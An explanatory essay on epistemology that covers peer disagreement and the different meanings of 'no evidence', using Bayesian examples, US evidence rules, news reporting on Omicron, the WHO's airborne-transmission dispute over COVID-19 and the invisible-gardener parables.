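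In his later paper, Christensen distinguishes two meanings of "peer" that he admits he had confused. Peers may be equally likely to respond *rationally* to the evidence, or equally likely to reach an *accurate* conclusion. If rationality is what matters, permissivism can weaken the case for conciliation, because a peer's different opinion needn't suggest that one's own is irrational. But the case survives if accuracy is what matters. A conflicting reading from another thermometer is a reason to doubt one's own, even though thermometers aren't rational. Elga also based his argument on accuracy, and explicitly denied that it committed him to uniqueness.

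Christensen illustrates this with two detectives, Bruno and Callie, who have solved many cases. When they have been confident of different suspects in the past, they have been right equally often. They disagree again, and an all-knowing oracle tells them that both have reasoned perfectly rationally. Bruno then has no reason to think his belief was irrational, but he still has good reason to think it may be false, because each of them has been wrong in at least half of their past disagreements.

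This also suggests an answer to Kelly's question about 0.7 and 0.68. Knowing that a lower credence would be *reasonable* is different from knowing that someone equally *accurate* has arrived at it. If the second fact is new to the person with 0.7, it can justify a small change. If she already knew it, she should have taken it into account before they met.

Christensen admits that permissivism can still undermine conciliation if it is extreme enough. Subjective Bayesians would allow a prior that gives Callie's opinion no weight. For conciliation to be a general requirement, some priors must be irrational. But ruling those out could still leave many rational priors, just as ruling out the prediction that emeralds will be blue next year doesn't settle exactly how confident to be that they will be green.

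Tokhadze (2017), in *Does Conciliationism Carry a Problematic Commitment to Uniqueness?*, thinks the answer depends on the kind of permissivism. Kelly's argument works against conciliationists who allow one person several rational options, but they can readily give up that claim. He thinks the argument fails against those who say only that people with different backgrounds can rationally differ. Many permissivists claim only this, so they could also accept conciliationism.

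A duty to move toward a peer's view therefore doesn't show whether evidence is independent of its interpreters. If uniqueness is true, at least one of the two doctors has misjudged the spots, and each has reason to suspect her own reading. If permissivism is true, both may have reasoned well, but their records still give them no reason to trust 77% more than 21%, so the average, 49%, may be the best estimate either can make until the laboratory results arrive.

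## How disputed evidence differs from no evidence

The two doctors who give Koplik spots ratios of 30 and 2.4 disagree about how likely measles is, but neither would say there is no evidence of it. In many other disputes people do say this, even when their opponents can cite plenty of evidence. Sometimes they are reporting a fact about the world, and sometimes they are only giving their opinion of evidence that both sides already know about.

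### Five meanings of "no evidence"

Suppose a woman says that a rare newt lives in the village pond, and her neighbour replies that there is no evidence of this. He may mean that nobody has looked. If so, the lack of sightings is just as likely with newts in the pond as without them, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the lack of sightings gives nobody a reason to change their mind.

He may instead mean that a naturalist spent a night at the pond and found nothing. Say she had a probability of 0.8 of reporting the newt if it lives there, and 0.1 if it doesn't, because she sometimes mistakes a common newt for the rare one. The ratio for finding nothing is then

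(1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.22

and someone who was 50% confident of the newt should drop to 18%.

The neighbour might also say that there is no evidence when he knows of some. Perhaps the woman has a photograph, and he thinks it is too blurred to count for much, or believes she took it at a different pond. Or he sits on a planning committee that may consider only surveys by licensed ecologists, so it has to ignore even a sharp photograph. With invented figures for the photographs, the meanings compare like this:

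| What the neighbour means | Likelihood ratio | Credence after, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has looked | 1 | 50% |
| Somebody looked and found nothing | 0.22 | 18% |
| The photograph is weak evidence | 1.5 | 60% |
| The photograph is irrelevant | 1, in his opinion | 50%, in his opinion |
| A rule excludes the photograph | 30 | 97%, though the committee must ignore it |

Absence of evidence is evidence of absence when somebody has made a reasonable search, but not when nobody has looked. If finding something would raise a person's confidence, finding nothing has to lower it. Before the naturalist went out, a person who was 50% confident that the newt was present should have expected a sighting with a probability of 0.45. A sighting would have raised her confidence to 89%, and a search that found nothing would have lowered it to 18%. The average of these two figures, weighted by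 how likely each outcome was, is the 50% she started with.

The more likely a search is to find a newt that is there, the more its failure should lower confidence that one is. A glance from the road might reveal the newt one time in ten, with no false sightings. If the glance reveals nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.9, which lowers a 50% probability only to 47%. Three failed nights by the naturalist would lower it from 50% to about 1% if the nights were independent. But if the newts hibernate and she went out three times in January, she learned almost nothing from the second and third visits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Quine and Ullian's advice that rational people drop a belief once they have tried in vain to find evidence for it, which is good advice only if they tried hard enough.

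The claims people argue about rarely have literally no evidence behind them. A comment on the forum post *there is no no evidence* gives homeopathy as an example. Most published papers on homeopathy report that it works, which is some evidence that it does, but the better trials and what physicists know about matter are much stronger evidence against it.

### Relevance and weight in court

American courts treat relevance and weight as separate questions. Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Test for Relevant Evidence* (2011), evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Its likelihood ratio only has to differ from 1. The jury decides how much weight to give it.

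The committee that drafted the rule gave the example of a defendant who bought a revolver shortly before a fatal shooting. Suppose a juror starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that he is the killer, and thinks the purchase is ten times as likely if he is than if he isn't. Her probability rises to about 1%. Nobody should convict him on that probability, but two more independent facts of the same strength would raise it to about 50%. The committee quoted a legal maxim, "A brick is not a wall", and thought any stricter test of relevance would be unworkable.

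The drafters also wrote that relevance is a relation between an item and something a party wants to prove, and that it depends on principles people have learned from experience or science. This resembles Longino's view that evidence depends on background beliefs. But a judge can be wrong about those principles. Relevance can also depend on a particular fact, and the drafters treat this as a separate problem. For example, a spoken warning shows that a person knew of a danger only if he heard it. Lawyers who disagree about whether the warning is relevant may be disagreeing about whether he was in the room.

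Courts also exclude some relevant evidence, such as what police find in an unlawful search. A bloody knife is just as good a sign of guilt whether or not the search that found it was lawful. The court excludes it for other reasons, and a neighbour who reads about it in the newspaper has no duty to disregard it. Rule 403, by contrast, allows a judge to exclude evidence when the danger of misleading or unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value. If jurors would give a gruesome photograph far more weight than it deserves, they may reach a more accurate verdict without seeing it.

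"There is no evidence" can be correct about what a court may consider and still be a bad guide to what happened. The same is true for scientific journals, health agencies and other institutions with strict rules about what they will accept.

### "No evidence" in the news

Reason's *Breaking an Addiction To False Certainty* quotes a December 2021 complaint about the phrase "no evidence" by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He says science journalists use it both for very plausible claims that nobody has checked and for claims that hard evidence has shown to be false. A reader who sees only the headline can't tell which one the journalist means.

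The next day the *Financial Times* used the phrase about a study of whether the Omicron variant of COVID-19 was milder than Delta. In *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post*, Alexander looked at forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict events. Forecasters had given a 72% chance that Omicron was less lethal than Delta. Their estimate fell to 63% when the study came out, but soon rose to 80%.

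If the study was the only reason for the drop, the forecasters gave it a likelihood ratio of about 0.66, treating it as weak evidence that Omicron was *not* less lethal. They added it to everything else they knew, and what they learned afterwards had a ratio of about 2.3 in the other direction. They may have overreacted to the study or responded to other news that day, so the figures show how people can use such a study but don't measure this one's quality.

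Alexander explains that the newspaper, like many others, meant that one study had failed to reject the null hypothesis, which here is that the two variants are equally severe. Suppose researchers would expect an estimate of about 2 standard errors if Omicron is milder. An estimate of 1.5 is below the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance, but it is 2.7 times as likely if Omicron is milder as if there is no difference. An estimate of 0.5 isn't significant either, but it is 2.7 times as likely if there is no difference. A journalist could report both studies as finding "no evidence", even though the first supports the claim that Omicron is milder and the second counts against it.

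Alexander's two meanings leave out a common case, in which the speaker knows there is evidence but considers it weak. A long dispute of this kind had begun the year before.

### Whether COVID-19 was airborne

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on Twitter that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". It believed that the virus spread mainly by contact and in droplets, which fall to the ground within about a metre. WHO's *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), a brief dated the next day, cited "current evidence" for this. If WHO was right, people mainly needed to keep their distance and wash their hands. If people also caught the virus by inhaling aerosols, smaller particles that float in the air, they also needed ventilation and better masks.

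In early July nearly 240 scientists published an open letter asking health authorities to take airborne spread seriously. They wrote that studies had shown "beyond any reasonable doubt" that infected people breathe out the virus in particles small enough to travel through a room. WHO's Benedetta Allegranzi responded, "There is some evidence emerging, but it is not definitive" (KPBS, 2020). Two days later, WHO's *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020) explained this position at length.

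Allegranzi's statement was much better than the March announcement, because she accepted that the evidence was relevant and disputed only its weight. The two sides also knew about many of the same observations. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, later answered most of WHO's points. (Several of them had argued for airborne spread since early 2020, so this is a history by one side of the dispute.)

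| Known by July 2020 | WHO's interpretation | Answer from Jimenez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks at a choir practice, in restaurants and in fitness classes | Aerosols are possible, but droplets and surfaces could also explain them | Large outbreaks had helped persuade experts that measles was airborne |
| Some studies found the virus's genetic material in hospital air, but none found live virus | Genetic material doesn't show that the air was infectious | Nobody had found live measles virus in air either |
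| Health workers in ordinary medical masks avoided infection | Aerosols did not spread the virus there | Many modern clinical spaces have very good ventilation |
| Most infections happened at close range | The virus spreads mainly by droplets and contact | Aerosols are also most concentrated at close range |

### The standards that kept evidence from counting

WHO discounted the outbreaks, usually on the grounds that something else could explain them. This shows only that the outbreaks didn't prove airborne spread. Suppose an outbreak like the choir's is three times as likely if the virus often spreads through the air as if it doesn't. Three independent outbreaks would then have a combined ratio of 27, enough to raise a credence of 20% to 87%. The real ratio was probably lower, since investigators are more likely to write up dramatic outbreaks, but there is no obvious reason it would be exactly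 1, the value at which the outbreaks would provide no evidence.

Infection at close range, by contrast, should have counted for little because both theories predicted it, but WHO took it as support for droplets. According to Jimenez and colleagues, American researchers made the same mistake in the 1940s. They reduced crowding in military barracks, found that fewer men fell ill, and concluded that droplets were responsible, forgetting that aerosols also thin out with distance.

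The standard of proof also differed between routes. WHO acknowledged in its July brief that no report had directly demonstrated infection from a contaminated surface. It still called this route likely, because researchers had found the virus on surfaces and similar viruses spread that way. It didn't accept the same kind of indirect evidence for air, though the cases weren't quite equal, since some researchers had found live virus on surfaces. Doctors had accepted tuberculosis as airborne only after an experiment, reported in 1962, in which researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three animals a month became infected, but none did in a second group whose air had passed under ultraviolet light.

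Another question was what sort of research to trust. Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021), in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, point out that most of WHO's advisers on infection control were hospital clinicians committed to evidence-based medicine, which prefers randomised trials. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* adds that the advisers engaged only to a limited extent with mechanistic evidence, such as measurements of how particles move. Nobody had formally ruled that evidence out, but the effect was much as if a court had excluded it.

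Finally, the two sides had different background beliefs about physics. WHO classed anything wider than 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) as a droplet, while aerosol scientists thought particles of up to about 100 microns could float. WHO also defined airborne spread as happening over long distances. If someone caught the virus by inhaling a 50-micron particle from a friend across a table, WHO would therefore call it droplet spread, while its critics would call it airborne. Part of the dispute was about definitions, but those definitions affected which masks nurses received.

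Jimenez and colleagues trace much of this to Charles Chapin, an American health official. In 1910 he wrote that there was no evidence that airborne infection was an appreciable factor in most common contagious diseases, and recommended discarding the idea as a working hypothesis. He treated the lack of evidence as if researchers had searched properly and found nothing, though they had poor means of searching at the time. A few decades earlier, Florence Nightingale had been sure of the reverse, that infection acted through the air, and saw no proof that contagion existed.

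WHO had some reason to be cautious in 2020, because high-grade masks were scarce and airborne spread was a frightening idea. Telling every hospital in the world to buy better masks requires more than a relevant fact. But opening a window is easy and doesn't require much proof, and Greenhalgh and colleagues note that Japan acted early on the possibility of airborne spread. A need for caution also doesn't justify announcing that the virus is *not* airborne.

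Better evidence eventually made the old position very hard to defend. People caught the virus at long range in quarantine hotels, where droplets couldn't have reached them. Patients in shared hospital rooms infected one another despite distance and barriers. These observations strongly supported airborne spread, even for someone who believed that close-range infection meant droplets, and similar evidence had led experts to accept that measles was airborne. WHO acknowledged in April 2021 that aerosols were important, and in December it updated a web page to say clearly that the virus spreads through the air at both short and long range.

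When a Quebec judge ruled in March 2021 that nurses needed better masks, 109 health professionals signed a letter disputing the science. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2026 that the UK's early guidance had been flawed because it was based on the assumption of contact spread and did not account for aerosols. In its first recommendation, reprinted by Patient Safety Learning, the Inquiry called for "a cautious approach to transmission risk" in future.

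None of this suggests that the evidence depended on WHO's opinion of it. If the choir's singers infected one another through the air, their outbreak was a sign of airborne spread from the day it happened. WHO's standards affected how soon its advisers recognised it as one.

### A neglected garden

Someone once asked Bertrand Russell what he would say if he died and God asked him why he hadn't believed. Russell is supposed to have answered, "Not enough evidence, God, not enough evidence." This is a complaint about the weight of the evidence. An atheist who says there is *no* evidence makes a stronger claim, and a believer can reply by pointing to religious experiences, reports of miracles or the order in nature.

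Evidence of this sort can weaken without any new observation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the way plants and animals suit their surroundings seemed to support the existence of a designer until Darwin proposed another explanation. Suppose people had put the probability of such well-adapted organisms at 0.9 with a designer and 0.01 without one, a ratio of 90. Anyone who then decides that natural selection would produce them with a probability of 0.8 should lower the ratio to about 1.1, which leaves only slight support for a designer.

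John Wisdom, a Cambridge philosopher, described a disagreement that is harder to resolve in his 1944 paper "Gods". Two people return to their neglected garden and find a few of the old plants doing surprisingly well among the weeds. One says that a gardener must have been coming. They ask the neighbours, but nobody has seen one. The first man suggests that the gardener works while people are asleep, and later that he is invisible. The other says that anyone who cared about the plants would have kept down the weeds. They examine everything carefully and study what happens to gardens that nobody looks after. They come to agree about all they have found and all they expect to find, but still disagree about whether there is a gardener.

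Bayes's rule accounts for part of this. Suppose the sceptic begins with a credence of 20% in an ordinary gardener, 1% in an invisible one and 79% in none. Both men think the healthy plants are three times as likely with either kind of gardener as with none. They also think an ordinary gardener had only a 5% chance of escaping notice, whereas an invisible one was certain to. The sceptic should end up 93% confident that there is no gardener. If his friend began at 20%, 40% and 40%, he should end up 74% confident of an invisible one. They can use the same likelihood ratios, so neither can fairly say that the other has no evidence.

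Wisdom thought that people could still argue rationally at this stage. He compared them to lawyers who agree on everything a man did but disagree about whether he took reasonable care. The lawyers draw attention to features of the case and compare it with others, and their reasons support a conclusion together, as the legs of a chair do. This describes well how lawyers argue about care, but it is less clear that it fits a gardener, because whether somebody comes at night doesn't depend on how people describe the garden.

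Antony Flew adapted the story in 1950, adding an electric fence and bloodhounds that detect nobody. His believer keeps qualifying the claim until it is hard to distinguish an invisible, intangible gardener from no gardener at all. Basil Mitchell replied with a story about a member of a wartime resistance who meets a stranger and comes to trust him completely. Later he sees the stranger sometimes helping the resistance and sometimes handing its members over to the enemy. He admits that this counts against the stranger but goes on trusting him.

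Mitchell's example shows that a person can keep a belief without denying that there is evidence against it. Whether this is reasonable depends on how good the original reason for trust was and how much evidence has since appeared against it. Mitchell's resistance member is still in a better position than Flew's believer, who no longer lets anything count against his belief.

### Whether "you have no evidence" can be simply true

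People who think evidence is independent of opinion will say that "there is no evidence" is true or false whatever either person thinks. A Holocaust denier who says it to a historian is wrong. But people who hold this view can still disagree about what counts as evidence. If the woman with the blurred photograph was 30% confident of the newt, the photograph raises this to 39%. For Williamson, that increase makes the photograph evidence if the woman knows what it shows, but Achinstein requires more than 50%.

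If evidence depends on background beliefs, a claim that there is no good evidence is incomplete unless it states the relevant beliefs. WHO's advisers might have said that there was no good evidence of airborne spread *given that close-range infection indicates droplets*. Longino would want them to state that assumption. Her advice is sound even if she is wrong about what evidence is, because critics could then have challenged the assumption directly.

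Permissivists can allow "there is no evidence" to be true by one person's standards and false by another's, but most of them have little use for this. If two people differ only in caution, like the users of Carnap's formula, the more cautious person can say "not enough for me" but can't say "none". Saying "none" would require a larger difference in standards, like the one between modern astronomers and Bellarmine over scripture.

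Rivals can usually agree on how to describe what they observe, as Hanson's microbiologists could, and then they disagree only about whether what they have described is relevant. This is a reply to those who may say that, because observation depends on theory, the two sides don't have the same data.

On all four views, the sentence is sometimes true without qualification. Someone who insists that the number of grains of sand on a beach is odd, when nobody has counted them, has no evidence. Neither does the woman if her photograph doesn't exist and she has nothing else. But the sentence is seldom true when competent people have examined the same facts and some of them think the facts are relevant. The opinion of those who do is a reason to doubt that the ratio is exactly 1. Even the neighbour who thinks the photograph comes from another pond should give it a little weight, unless he is certain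 that it does.

### What each side would expect if it were wrong

People who disagree about whether there is any evidence can ask each other what they would expect to see if they were wrong. In 2020, a supporter of the droplet theory of COVID-19 could have answered that people would catch the virus from someone they had never been near. A supporter of airborne spread could have answered that infections would stop at two metres and that ventilation would make no difference. Investigators could look for either result, and they found the first.

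It helps to write the answers down before looking at the result, because almost any result seems compatible with a theory afterwards. It also helps if each person says *how likely* the result would be if they were right and if they were wrong, since the likelihood ratio compares those two probabilities. If the droplet theorist had said that a choir outbreak was equally likely either way, the two sides could have discussed why he thought so, which was a question about singing, particles and the air in the room.

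Someone who answers that nothing would look different may still be right, and so may the man who believes in an invisible gardener. But if he would expect the same flowers without a gardener, he can't offer them as evidence for one. Likewise, his friend can't offer the weeds as evidence against a gardener if the friend would expect the same weeds with one.
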